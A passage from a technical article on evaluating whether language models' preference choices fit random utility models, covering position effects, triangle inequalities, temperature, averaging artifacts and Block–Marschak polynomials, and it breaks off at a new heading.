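The example shows that GPT-4o's choices depended on what the options were, but a simpler mechanism could produce the same answers. Suppose being listed first adds a fixed amount to an option's log-odds. Content then decides the choice when the options differ a lot in value, and position decides it when they are close. Averaging would improve the predictions in this case too, because it removes an influence that a single score per outcome can't represent. So the better fit supports averaging, but it doesn't show that "A" expresses indifference.

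The two explanations differ for weak preferences. Suppose that being listed first adds 3 to an option's log-odds of being picked, and that the model's preference for x over y adds 1 to the log-odds of x. The model then picks x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% of the time when x comes second. It usually picks whichever option comes first, even though it prefers x. Averaged over both orders, it picks x 55% of the time, compared with 73% if position had no effect.

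Buchanan and Foster avoid this by correcting the log-odds instead of the frequencies. They average the log-odds of A over B across the two orders, which in the example gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, or 73%. The method requires the position effect to be equally strong in both orders. It also works poorly with small samples, because twenty identical answers imply infinite log-odds. The 55% is still the right forecast for a user whose options appear in random order.

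Their portfolio data fit the view that position matters most when options are close. The open-weight models never picked the same position in both orders when one portfolio was clearly better. They did so in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk and in 42% of pairs with equal fitted utility, and most also strongly favoured one position when the portfolios were identical. But two options can be close without the model being indifferent between them. A model that is exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000 should take $3,500 over the car. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,500, it would be answering by position across a range of amounts, and the three amounts Mazeika and colleagues report are too far apart to rule this out.

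Other results suggest that position does more than break ties. Reusens and colleagues found order effects in every model they analysed, and in smaller models the effects were too severe for them to estimate what the model would pay for each hotel feature. Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the order changed the ranking of moral wrongs, or the way the choices failed to form a ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok's ranking was almost inverted, and physical harm moved from the worst wrong to the second least bad. The wrongs in each set were of roughly similar severity, so many of the comparisons may have been close. Even so, an evaluator who used only one order would have reported a confident ranking that depended heavily on that order.

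### A model that always picks the first option

Averaging over both orders is most misleading when the content plays no part at all. Imagine a model that picks whichever option comes first, and an evaluator who asks it about a, b and c:

| Order of the options | Picks a over b | Picks b over c | Picks a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

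A mixture of orderings fits the averaged frequencies perfectly. Equal weights on all six orderings produce them, and so does an even mix of abc and its reverse, cba. Both mixtures can be extended to any number of alternatives. This model will therefore pass every test for a mixture of orderings that uses the averaged pairwise frequencies. More samples won't change the result, because the averages are exactly one half.

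Looking at only one order is no better. The always-first model appears to always follow the ranking abc when the prompts are alphabetical and cba when they are reversed. The evaluator can detect the problem only by comparing the two orders, because the model's choice from each pair changes when the order is reversed. A model that answers at random would pick a over b half the time in each order, and so would one that draws the rankings abc and cba equally often whatever the layout. The always-first model picks a over b in every alphabetical prompt and in no reversed prompt, a difference of 100 percentage points.

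Ten answers per order are enough to detect a difference this large, but smaller differences require more. If the true probabilities are near one half, the difference between the orders has a standard error of about 22 percentage points with ten answers per order and 10 points with fifty.

Partial position effects also push averages towards one half, which makes a mixture of orderings easier to fit. When Wasson and colleagues averaged Gemini's choices over both orders of the options and six levels of severity, the averages fitted a mixture, although none of the twelve separate sets of choices did. Żatuchin recommends recording the position of the chosen option in every trial so that the analysis can include the position effect.

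Economists can model how the presentation of options affects choices within random utility theory. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, model shoppers who see a label such as "best-seller" on some products. A label can raise a product in a shopper's ranking but never lower it, and the researcher records choice frequencies separately for each arrangement of labels.

This theory is testable. Suppose 70% of shoppers pick a when nothing has a label, 45% do when only b or only c has one, and 10% do when both have one. Each label on its own draws away 25% of shoppers, so the two together can draw away at most 50%. At least 20% should then still pick a, not 10%, so no population of shoppers who follow the theory could produce these figures.

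In a pairwise prompt, being listed first could serve as the label. Each alternative would then have two entries in every ordering, one for being listed first and one for being listed second. The model that always picks the first option would fit if every listed-first entry ranked above every listed-second entry, and an evaluator who saw those orderings would know that position had decided the choices.

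## Testing whether any mixture of orderings fits

Once an evaluator has a choice probability for every pair, they can test whether any latent distribution over orderings could have produced these probabilities, without having to find the distribution. Three probabilities are sometimes enough to rule out every distribution.

### The triangle inequality

Suppose each ordering of three alternatives x, y and z gains one point for putting x above y, gains another for putting y above z, and loses one for putting x above z. No ordering can score above 1, because one that gains both points must also put x above z and so lose a point.

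A latent distribution is a weighted average of orderings, so the average score can't exceed 1. The average of the first point is simply the probability that the drawn ordering puts x above y, and the other two terms work the same way. This gives the *triangle inequality*:

$$P(x\text{ over }y)+P(y\text{ over }z)-P(x\text{ over }z)\le 1$$

The name comes from an equivalent form, P(x over y) ≤ P(x over z) + P(z over y). If these probabilities were distances, the direct route from x to y would be no longer than the detour through z.

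The inequality must hold for every assignment of the alternatives to its terms. For three alternatives, this means that P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) must lie between 1 and 2. The three probabilities in the first section's worked example pass, since 0.70 + 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.80. A perfect cycle fails because its sum is 3 or 0, depending on its direction.

With three alternatives, satisfying the rule also guarantees that some mixture of orderings fits. The three pairwise probabilities are the coordinates of a point in a cube. Six of the cube's eight corners are orderings, and the other two are cycles. The rule cuts off the two cyclic corners and leaves exactly the points that are weighted averages of the six orderings.

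Two-thirds of the cube fits a mixture, so three arbitrary probabilities will often pass the test. The test is much harder to pass with more alternatives. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) reports that only 5% of all possible sets of pairwise probabilities over five alternatives fit a mixture.

### Six or more alternatives

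For up to five alternatives, the triangle inequalities are sufficient, so an evaluator only needs to check every group of three. With six or more, a set of probabilities can satisfy all the inequalities and still not fit any mixture of orderings.

Suppose a, b and c are cheap phones and d, e and f are expensive ones. A model picks the cheap phone half the time when choosing between a and d, b and e, or c and f. In every other comparison of a cheap phone with an expensive one, it always picks the expensive one. It splits evenly between any two cheap phones and between any two expensive ones. These choice rates satisfy every triangle inequality.

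But suppose one drawn ordering put a above d and also b above e. Whichever of a and b ranked higher would then be above both d and e, so the model would sometimes pick a over e or b over d, which it never does. Each draw can therefore contain at most one of the three upsets, so their probabilities can't sum to more than 1, but they sum to 1.5.

The number of conditions like this grows quickly as alternatives are added, so evaluators search for the weights directly. Wasson and colleagues had seven alternatives, which make 21 pairs and 5,040 orderings. They wrote each ordering as a string of 21 zeros and ones, one digit per pair, and searched by computer for a way to weight the strings that would reproduce the model's 21 probabilities. If no such weights exist, no mixture of orderings fits those probabilities.

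The general test measures the distance between the observed choice probabilities and those predicted by the closest mixture of orderings, which distinguishes a near miss from a perfect cycle, as a yes-or-no test can't. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and it is zero if a mixture fits. For a model that always picks x over y, always picks y over z, and picks x over z half the time, the closest mixture predicts probabilities of 0.83, 0.83 and 0.67, so each is off by one-sixth. The same method works for menus of three or more options, because an ordering also determines the choice from those.

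The test is difficult because there are so many orderings. Chang and colleagues calculate that storing the orderings of 13 alternatives, with one bit per pair, takes about 61 gigabytes. They also prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. They therefore replace the list of orderings with a network. Each node is a subset of the alternatives, and each link adds one alternative, so a path from the empty set to the full set gives an ordering from worst to best. With 18 alternatives, the network has about 2.4 million links, compared with more than six quadrillion orderings. The share of draws that pass along a link is called a Block–Marschak polynomial.

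Sampled frequencies can break the rules even if the true probabilities don't. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, a paper on choices by people, uses an equal mixture of the orderings xyz, yzx and zxy. This mixture gives probabilities of 2/3 for x over y, 2/3 for y over z and 1/3 for x over z, which are exactly at the limit the rules allow. An evaluator who collected twenty answers per pair from such a chooser would see a violation more than 40% of the time.

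The test must therefore determine whether the distance is larger than sampling error alone would produce. Statisticians usually do this with the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times. Si explains that the standard bootstrap fails here because the distance behaves erratically at the edges and corners of the set of mixtures. Si uses a modified version that remains valid there, as do Chang and colleagues.

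### Majority choices and mixtures

A more familiar check looks only at which option wins each pair. *Weak stochastic transitivity* holds if the majority choices over all pairs fit one ordering, with an even split counting as agreement. It is the same as the lenient test for a single ordering that Wasson and colleagues use. It might seem that choices which pass this check must also fit a mixture, or the reverse. Two examples from Wasson and colleagues show that neither is true:

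| x over y | y over z | x over z | Majorities fit one ordering | Triangle sum | Some mixture fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes | 1.5 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | No | 0.8 | Yes |

No mixture of orderings can produce the top row's probabilities, which the first section used as an example, even though their majorities agree with xyz. The probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 give a cycle of majorities, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each 60% of the time. A mixture can still produce them, with a weight of 0.4 on xyz and 0.2 each on yzx, zxy and zyx.

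The two checks fail for different reasons. Si discusses a set much like the one in the top row, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. No mixture fits it, but a chooser with a single fixed ranking could produce it if x and z were hard to compare. Two laptops, for instance, are harder to compare when they differ in brand and operating system than when they differ only in colour. So failing the mixture test shows that drawing orderings from a fixed distribution can't fully explain the choices, but the chooser may still have a ranking.

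Fixed scores with independent noise, as in the logit model, have to meet a stricter condition than either check. If x usually beats y and y usually beats z, then x must beat z at a rate at least as high as the higher of those two rates. Si gives the example of a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. A single list of scores can't produce this, because the last figure would have to be at least 84%. A mixture of orderings can produce these figures if 39% of choosers put fruit snacks first and most of the rest prefer KitKat, then M&M's, then fruit snacks.

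### The same model at different temperatures

For one-token answers, the result of the mixture test can depend on the temperature. Dividing the logits by the temperature moves every choice probability towards or away from one half, but never across it. The majority choices and the result for weak stochastic transitivity are therefore the same at every temperature above zero. The result for the triangle inequality can change because it depends on the size of the probabilities.

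| Temperature | Starting from 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | Triangle sum | Starting from 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | Triangle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.31 | 1.08 (fails) | 0.99, 0.99, 0.50 | 1.48 (fails) |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.80 (passes) | 0.90, 0.90, 0.50 | 1.30 (fails) |
| 3 | 0.53, 0.53, 0.47 | 0.60 (passes) | 0.68, 0.68, 0.50 | 0.85 (passes) |

For 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the three probabilities around the cycle are equal, so their sum reaches the limit of 2 when each is 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1. The odds are 1.5 to 1 at a temperature of 1, and 1.5^(1/τ) to 1 at a temperature of τ. They reach 2 to 1 when τ = ln 1.5 / ln 2, or about 0.585, and no mixture fits below that temperature. For 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the same kind of calculation shows that the result changes at a temperature of exactly 2.

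The rows of the table describe the same model at different sampling temperatures. An evaluator who reports that a model's answers "come from a mixture of orderings" at a temperature of 1 may therefore have to withdraw the claim at 0.5. At a high enough temperature, every set of pairwise probabilities passes the test, because all the probabilities approach one half, and a mixture with equal weights on all orderings gives one half for every pair.

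A low temperature can also hide a violation. At a temperature of 1, probabilities of 0.9 for x over y, 0.9 for y over z and 0.6 for x over z exceed the triangle limit by 0.2. At 0.1, the model picks x over z 98% of the time and almost always picks x over y and y over z, so the excess falls below 0.02. Twenty answers per pair will then usually be unanimous and look consistent with the single ordering xyz.

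The result of a mixture test therefore applies to a model at a particular temperature. An evaluator who has the token probabilities can check other temperatures without sampling again, because the probabilities at one temperature determine those at all the others.

### Rankings of moral wrongs

Wasson and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Each prompt described two acts and asked which was morally worse. Each act broke one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical wellbeing. The most severe group includes a boy setting traps to kill stray cats and a US ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans.

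There were six groups of seven acts, from most to least severe. Wasson and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and kept the orders separate, which gave twelve sets of choice probabilities for each model and sixty in all. The table counts the sets that passed each test:

| Model | One ordering, followed at least half the time | One ordering, followed at least 90% of the time | Mixture of orderings |
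|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Of the 60 sets, 13 fitted both a mixture of orderings and, under the lenient test, a single ordering. Another 23 fitted a single ordering but no mixture, and 24 fitted neither. No set fitted a mixture but not a single ordering, as a cycle like 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 would. If these models had several moral rankings and drew one at a time, some such cycles might have appeared.

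The count of 13 is low partly because the mixture test is exacting when a model is confident. Suppose a model picks x over y 99% of the time, y over z 99% of the time, and x over z 97% of the time. Its choices almost always follow the ordering xyz, and it passes the strict test for one ordering. But the triangle sum is 1.01, so no mixture fits. Something like this happened with Llama 4, whose only set to pass the strict test failed the mixture test. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly, so sampling error could not explain a narrow miss, and they recorded only whether each set passed.

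They also sampled at a temperature of 1. A higher temperature would have increased the count of 13 without changing the 36, so the 36 is the more reliable figure. It implies that the majority choices in 24 sets contained a cycle at any temperature.

Even the sets that passed were often unstable. Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the particular cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. It changed whether one ordering fitted in 8 cases and whether a mixture fitted in 5. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders at three of the six levels of severity. DeepSeek's result was the same at one level, and the other three models' results changed at every level.

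### Why averaging can create a pass

Many evaluators average over orders, wordings or similar items before testing, which can hide failures on the separate sets. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, the choices of four of the five models fitted both a single ordering and a mixture. Only Llama 4 failed after averaging, although Gemini had passed the mixture test no more often than Llama 4 on the separate sets. All four averaged rankings put physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people did in an earlier study. A reader who saw only the averages would conclude that the models share a coherent and fairly human moral hierarchy.

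If every separate set passes, the average must pass too, because averaging the weights of the mixtures that fit the sets gives a mixture that fits the average. But the average can also pass when every separate set fails. Suppose a model always picks x over y, y over z and z over x with one prompt, and makes the opposite choices with another. No ordering produces either cycle, so no mixture fits either set. Averaged over the two prompts, the model picks each option in a pair half the time, and a mixture always fits those rates.

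Averaging can therefore create a fit to a mixture but never destroy one, whereas it can create or destroy a fit to a single ordering. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, one set has probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 for x over y, y over z and x over z, which agree with the ordering xyz. Another has 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which agree with yzx. Their averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so the majorities form a cycle, with x over y, y over z and z over x.

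Wasson and colleagues call the passes after averaging an artifact and say that the averaged rankings match none of the separate ones. That is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches the one it gave in both orders at the fourth level of severity. Its average therefore reflects at least some of what the model did.

Averaging over the two orders can also reveal a real ranking. Suppose a model has fixed scores of 0 for x, 1.5 for y and 3 for z, and being listed first adds 3 to an option's log-odds:

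| Order in the prompt | x over y | y over z | x over z | Triangle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 1.14 (fails) |
| Reversed | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 (passes) |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.58 (passes) |

When the options are presented in alphabetical order, no mixture fits the choices, and the majority choices suggest the ranking xyz, the reverse of the model's scores. A mixture does fit the averages across presentation orders, which give the correct ranking, zyx. The position effect caused the failure here, and averaging removed it.

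An evaluator can tell this case from the opposite cycles by comparing the two orders pair by pair. A constant position effect shifts the log-odds of every pair by the same amount towards the option listed first. With the opposite cycles, the model would favour the first option in some pairs and the second in others. This defence doesn't work for averages over severity, because each level used different acts. Those averages describe a ranking of seven principles that no single prompt tested.

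### Gambles and portfolios

Song and colleagues earlier found very few failures in ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They used five sets of five gambles from experiments on human transitivity. One choice was between a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 and an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75. They gave each model every pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices across the ten models.

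Song and colleagues tested each combination of model, gambles and format twice, once for weak stochastic transitivity and once for a mixture of orderings. They counted a test as failed only if the data favoured unrestricted probabilities over the hypothesis by more than about three to one. Of the 600 tests, 11 failed, and 10 of those were tests of the mixture. All the failures came from models with chat or instruction training, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the prompt gave the chances as percentages and the prizes with a dollar sign, although the gambles were the same in every format.

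These passes are weak evidence that the models had preferences. Song and colleagues pooled the two presentation orders before testing, so a model that always picked the first gamble would have chosen each gamble in a pair half the time. Their method would strongly favour a mixture for such a model, because one half on every pair lies at the centre of the 5% of possibilities that a mixture allows. It would give little evidence for or against weak stochastic transitivity, because small sampling errors around one half produce cycles about as often as arbitrary probabilities do. Results for the base models, which had no chat training, consistently favoured the mixture. These models may have drawn from several orderings, but position effects or random answers would have produced the same result.

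Buchanan and Foster avoided this problem by correcting for position, and their twelve models still ranked portfolios very consistently. Each open-weight model received 1,080 prompts, covering the three pairs in each group of portfolios in both orders. Four models' choices never formed a cycle. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest consistency score, 86%, and the smaller Qwen3 the next lowest, 96%.

The score reflects only majority choices. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.6 would count as consistent, even though their triangle sum is 1.3 and no mixture of orderings fits them. The high scores therefore show that the models' majority choices rarely formed cycles, but not whether a mixture of orderings could reproduce their probabilities.

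### Larger menus

Pairwise choices are also not a full test, because the same latent distribution over orderings must predict choices from larger menus. If an ordering ranks x first in a large menu, it also ranks x first in any smaller menu that includes x. So under any mixture, adding an option can't raise the probability of choosing one already on the menu. If a model splits evenly between x and y but picks x 60% of the time once z is added, no mixture fits all its choices, even if one fits its pairwise choices.

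Chang and colleagues tested this on the largest scale so far. They told GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash that they were spending their own money on an Apple Watch and had to reply with only the number of their choice. The 18 watches differed in features such as size, colour and price. The 8,807 menus included every pair, every group of three, and 3% of the menus of each larger size. Each model answered 2,000 times per menu, or 17.6 million times in total, with the watches in a new random order each time.

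No mixture of orderings fitted either model. The distance was 13.39 for GPT-6 Luna (95% confidence interval 11.94 to 14.84) and 7.22 for DeepSeek (5.45 to 8.99). The p-value was zero to three decimal places for both. Moving ten percentage points from one watch to another in each of the 8,807 menus would produce a distance of about 13, and a distance of 7.22 corresponds to moving between five and six points per menu. These departures are moderate, but far larger than sampling error can explain with 2,000 answers per menu.

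Averaging over random orders can't explain the rejection either. Suppose the 18 watches always appeared in one fixed sequence, with absent ones left out. If a mixture of orderings fitted the choices for every such sequence, a mixture would also fit the averages over all sequences. No mixture fits those averages, so for at least some sequences, no mixture fits the choices.

Chang and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek deviates less from stochastic rationality than GPT-6 Luna, and the difference is significant at the 10% level. This doesn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek's preferences are more coherent. A model that chooses less decisively has probabilities closer to an even split, and it can deviate less because a mixture of orderings can always produce an even split. Raising the temperature helps a model pass the test for the same reason.

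In Buchanan and Foster's results for larger menus, the odds between two portfolios often shifted when the menu also included a clearly worse third one. The logit model with fixed scores requires constant odds, but random utility in general doesn't, so these shifts don't by themselves rule out a mixture of orderings.

For example, suppose half of a chooser's orderings put a cheap watch first and half put an expensive one first, so the odds between them are 1:1. If the expensive watch is then also offered in a second colour, and the orderings that favour it split evenly between the colours, the cheap watch keeps its 50% and each expensive one gets 25%. The odds between the original two watches become 2:1, even though the mixture of orderings hasn't changed.

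Even so, a mixture can't easily explain the effect of adding a clearly worse portfolio. If every ordering puts it last, adding it changes none of the choices, and the odds between the original two stay the same. A large change in odds is hardest to explain when the model almost never picks the new portfolio and one of the original two gains share. But measuring the change in odds can make a small change look large. If a model's preference for one portfolio falls from 99.9% to 98.5%, the odds change by a factor of fifteen, although only 1.4% of the choices change. So the shifts rule out a single fixed list of scores, but they are evidence against mixtures only to the extent that an original portfolio's share rose.

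### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what the models compared. Each portfolio in Buchanan and Foster's study had two numbers, so a model could rank portfolios by trading one off against the other. The acts in Wasson and colleagues' study had no common scale, and more of the comparisons may have been close.

The number of alternatives also matters. Five gambles give 10 probabilities to fit and seven moral wrongs give 21, but the 18 watches give tens of thousands, most of them from menus of more than three. Each added menu raises both the chance that there is some inconsistency and the chance of detecting it.

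The studies also used different standards of proof. Song and colleagues required substantial evidence of a violation from twenty pooled answers per pair. Chang and colleagues had 2,000 answers per menu, and Wasson and colleagues had exact probabilities, so any violation beyond rounding error counted. If a model's true probabilities were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, a conventional 5% test of that one triangle inequality would detect the violation only about two times in three with twenty answers per pair, but almost always with a hundred. The same model can therefore pass with a small sample and fail with a large one.

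All four studies asked for a bare answer, so their results may not carry over to deployed models that reason before they choose. If reasoning makes a model give the same answer every time, all of its choice probabilities are 0 or 1. A mixture then fits its pairwise choices only if a single ordering does, so the two tests become equivalent. If the answers still vary, the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities by sampling complete responses. Seven alternatives form 21 pairs, so sampling each pair 100 times in each order takes 4,200 responses for a single wording and temperature.

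## Why matching frequencies do not fix the distribution over orderings

Suppose an evaluator knows every choice probability exactly, and some mixture of orderings fits them all. These probabilities usually don't determine which orderings the model draws or how often, because many distributions over orderings produce the same choice probabilities.

### Pairwise choices

If the evaluator offers only pairs, different distributions over orderings can produce the same choice frequencies with as few as three alternatives. When a model picks each option half the time in every pair, as the always-first model does on average, its choices fit both an equal mix of all six orderings and an equal mix of just abc and cba. A model with the first mix has no overall leaning, while one with the second always ranks b in the middle and switches between two opposite views.

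Offering all three alternatives at once distinguishes the two distributions. If all six orderings have equal weight, the model picks each alternative a third of the time. If abc and cba each have half the weight, it picks a and c half the time each and never picks b.

An ordering and its reverse disagree about every pair, so adding equal weight to both adds the same amount to each side of every comparison. An evaluator can therefore move the same amount of weight from abc to acb as from cba to bca without changing any pairwise probability. This is why both sets of weights in the first section fitted probabilities of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.45. The second set has 0.15 more on each of abc and cba, 0.10 less on each of acb and bca, and 0.05 less on each of bac and cab.

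Pairwise choices among three alternatives determine the distribution over orderings only when they lie on the boundary of what a mixture of orderings can produce. In the simplest case, a model that always picks a over b, b over c and a over c must always draw the ordering abc. A less obvious case is Si's equal mixture of xyz, yzx and zxy. Its pairwise probabilities reach the limit set by the triangle inequality, so any mixture that fits them can contain only orderings that also reach that limit. Only these three do, and the probabilities fix the weight of each at one-third.

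### Three alternatives and every menu

With three alternatives, adding the full menu always fixes the distribution. Consider how often the model picks b from {b, c}, and how often it still picks b once a is available too. The orderings that choose b from the pair are abc, bac and bca. Only bac and bca choose b from all three. The difference is the weight of abc:

$$\nu(abc)=P_{\{b,c\}}(b)-P_{\{a,b,c\}}(b)$$

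In the first section's table, b's share falls from 0.55 to 0.25 once a is on the menu, so the ordering abc has a weight of 0.30. Under the rival weights, the share falls from 0.55 to 0.10, so abc has a weight of 0.45. The same subtraction with the letters rearranged gives the other five weights. As Turansick notes, this result goes back to Block and Marschak.

The subtraction works because it shows which alternatives rank above b and which rank below. With three alternatives, if b ranks below a and above c, the full ordering must be a, b, c. With four, knowing that c ranks below a and b and above d does not determine the order of a and b.

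### Fishburn's example

Peter Fishburn published the standard example of this failure in 1998. The first chooser draws abcd half the time and badc half the time. The second draws abdc half the time and bacd half the time. Their choice probabilities agree on every menu:

| Menu | First chooser's picks (abcd, badc) | Second chooser's picks (abdc, bacd) | Choice probabilities for both |
|---|---|---|---|
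| {a, b} | a, b | a, b | a ½, b ½ |
| {c, d} | c, d | d, c | c ½, d ½ |
| {a, c} | a, a | a, a | a 1 |
| {a, b, c} | a, b | a, b | a ½, b ½ |
| {b, c, d} | b, b | b, b | b 1 |
| {a, b, c, d} | a, b | a, b | a ½, b ½ |

The other five of the eleven menus with two or more alternatives follow the same pattern. All four orderings put a and b above c and d. If a menu contains both a and b, each chooser picks each of them half the time. If it contains only one of them, both choosers always pick that one. On the only remaining menu, {c, d}, both choosers pick each alternative half the time.

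But the choosers differ in which preferences occur together. Half the time, the first draws abcd, which puts a over b and c over d. The second never draws an ordering that does both, since abdc puts d over c and bacd puts b over a.

Suppose a is a clinic in Leeds, b a clinic in York, c a park in Leeds and d a park in York. Each ordering that the first chooser draws favours one city for both the clinic and the park, while each ordering that the second draws favours one city for the clinic and the other for the park. An evaluator testing whether a model favours one city over the other would find the same choice frequencies in both cases.

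If the model draws a new ordering for every question, this difference does not affect any individual choice. It matters when one draw determines several choices, as when an agent ranks all four projects in a single budget. It also matters to anyone describing the model as holding particular views.

Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, compare the problem to a table for which only the row and column totals are available:

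| | c over d | d over c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a over b** | abcd | abdc | ½ |
| **b over a** | bacd | badc | ½ |
| **Total** | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The choice probabilities determine the totals but not the four cells. If abcd has weight t, then badc must also have weight t, and the other two orderings must have weight ½ − t each. Any t from 0 to ½ gives the same choice probabilities. Fishburn's two choosers are at t = 0 and t = ½, and a chooser that draws all four orderings equally often is at t = ¼.

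### What the choice probabilities measure

A *Block–Marschak polynomial* extends the subtraction for three alternatives to any number. For an alternative x in a menu A, the polynomial q(x, A) is the total weight of the orderings that put x above the rest of A but below everything outside A. The formula is

$$q(x,A)=\sum_{B\supseteq A}(-1)^{|B\setminus A|}\,P_B(x)$$

The sum covers A and every larger menu B that contains it. A term is positive if B has an even number of extra alternatives and negative if it has an odd number. For c in the menu {c, d}, this gives

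$$q(c,\{c,d\})=P_{\{c,d\}}(c)-P_{\{a,c,d\}}(c)-P_{\{b,c,d\}}(c)+P_{\{a,b,c,d\}}(c)$$

The first term includes every ordering with c above d. The second subtracts the orderings in which c is also above a, and the third subtracts those in which c is also above b. Orderings with c above both a and b have then been subtracted twice, so the last term adds them back once. The result is the combined weight of abcd and bacd. In Fishburn's example it is ½ − 0 − 0 + 0 = ½ for both choosers.

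The mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that some mixture of orderings fits the choice probabilities for all menus if and only if none of these polynomials is negative. Two distributions over orderings give the same choice probabilities on every menu if and only if they give the same value for every polynomial. An evaluator who has these probabilities can therefore work out how often a given set of alternatives ranks above x, but not how the alternatives within that set rank against each other in the same draws.

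Falmagne's condition is also much simpler than the known conditions for pairwise choices. For seven alternatives, it involves 448 polynomials. For pairs alone, the complete set of conditions for seven alternatives describes a shape with 87,472 faces, according to *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data* (2021). *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives* (Kono, Saito and Sandroni, 2023) notes that researchers have sought a general list without redundant conditions since the 1980s and haven't found one.

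### Where the paths cross

A diagram makes it easier to see why the polynomials leave the distribution open. It is the network of menus that Chang and colleagues use for their test, read in the opposite direction. It starts with the full menu, and each link removes one alternative. An ordering traces a path by removing its favourite, then its second choice, and so on until nothing is left:

| Ordering | Path |
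|---|---|
| abcd | {a, b, c, d} → {b, c, d} → {c, d} → {d} → empty |
| badc | {a, b, c, d} → {a, c, d} → {c, d} → {c} → empty |
| abdc | {a, b, c, d} → {b, c, d} → {c, d} → {c} → empty |
| bacd | {a, b, c, d} → {a, c, d} → {c, d} → {d} → empty |

The flow along the link that removes x from A is q(x, A). For both of Fishburn's choosers, half the draws reach {c, d} from {b, c, d} and half from {a, c, d}. Half then go to {d} and half to {c}. The choice probabilities fix these four flows, but not how the draws from each earlier set divide between {d} and {c}. Similarly, passenger counts for each line into and out of a station don't show how many people changed from one particular line to another.

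The mathematician Samuel Fiorini used this network to give a shorter proof of Falmagne's result. *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (Doignon and Saito, 2022) explains the key step. The flow into each node between the start and the end equals the flow out, and any such flow in a network without loops is a weighted mixture of paths from start to end. Since each path is an ordering, non-negative polynomials always yield a latent distribution over orderings.

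Turansick gives a procedure for finding one. It picks a path whose links all have some flow, gives that path's ordering a weight equal to the smallest flow on the path, subtracts that amount from every link on the path, and repeats until no flow is left. In Fishburn's example, starting with the path for abcd leaves only badc and gives the first chooser, while starting with abdc leaves only bacd and gives the second. The data provide no reason to start with one path rather than the other.

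### When only one distribution fits

Turansick proves that a distribution is unique unless it gives positive weight to two orderings that cross. Two orderings cross if they have the same group of alternatives at the top but order both that group and the remaining alternatives differently. For example, abcde and baced both put a and b at the top, in opposite orders, and also disagree about d and e. Their paths meet at {c, d, e}, share the link to {d, e} and then separate. Swapping the bottom parts of the two orderings gives abced and bacde without changing any choice probability.

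Matching frequencies can fail to fix the distribution over orderings only when there are at least four alternatives, because the top group and the rest must each contain at least two to have two possible arrangements.

With four alternatives, the 24 orderings form six groups of four, one for each possible top pair. Fishburn's example uses the group with a and b on top. If the choice frequencies determine a distribution uniquely, it can't use both abcd and badc, or both abdc and bacd, so it uses at most two orderings from this group. The same limit applies to the other five groups, so the distribution uses at most 12 orderings in total.

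With complete data, identifying which orderings a model uses is no easier than identifying their exact weights. Turansick shows that if more than one distribution fits the data, at least two of them use different sets of orderings. Fishburn's choosers are an extreme case because they have no ordering in common.

The data can still rule orderings out. If a polynomial is zero, its link has no flow, so every ordering whose path contains that link has zero weight. If every link on an ordering's path has some flow, at least one fitting distribution gives that ordering positive weight, but others may not. With four or more alternatives, an evaluator can therefore never confirm that a model uses every possible ordering, even if it does.

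McClellon (2015), in *Unique Random Utility Representations*, shows that with four or more alternatives, a distribution that gives some weight to every ordering is never the only one that fits, because it always includes crossing orderings. For example, moving a little weight from abcd and badc to abdc and bacd produces a second distribution with the same choice probabilities.

Turansick's version of this result, which needs only the choice data, implies that with four or more alternatives the distribution is unique only if some polynomial is exactly zero. A finite sample can't establish that. For example, the probability of choosing b from {b, c, d} would have to stay exactly the same when a joins the menu, and an evaluator who finds no significant change may still have missed a small one.

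Even when several distributions match the frequencies, they may differ only slightly. A swap can move no more weight than the rarer of the two orderings has. If a model draws abcd 99% of the time, the other orderings together have only 1% of the weight, so swaps can't change the distribution much. The problem is serious when several crossing orderings each have substantial weight, which is also when it would be most interesting to describe the model as having several rankings.

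### Chains of swaps

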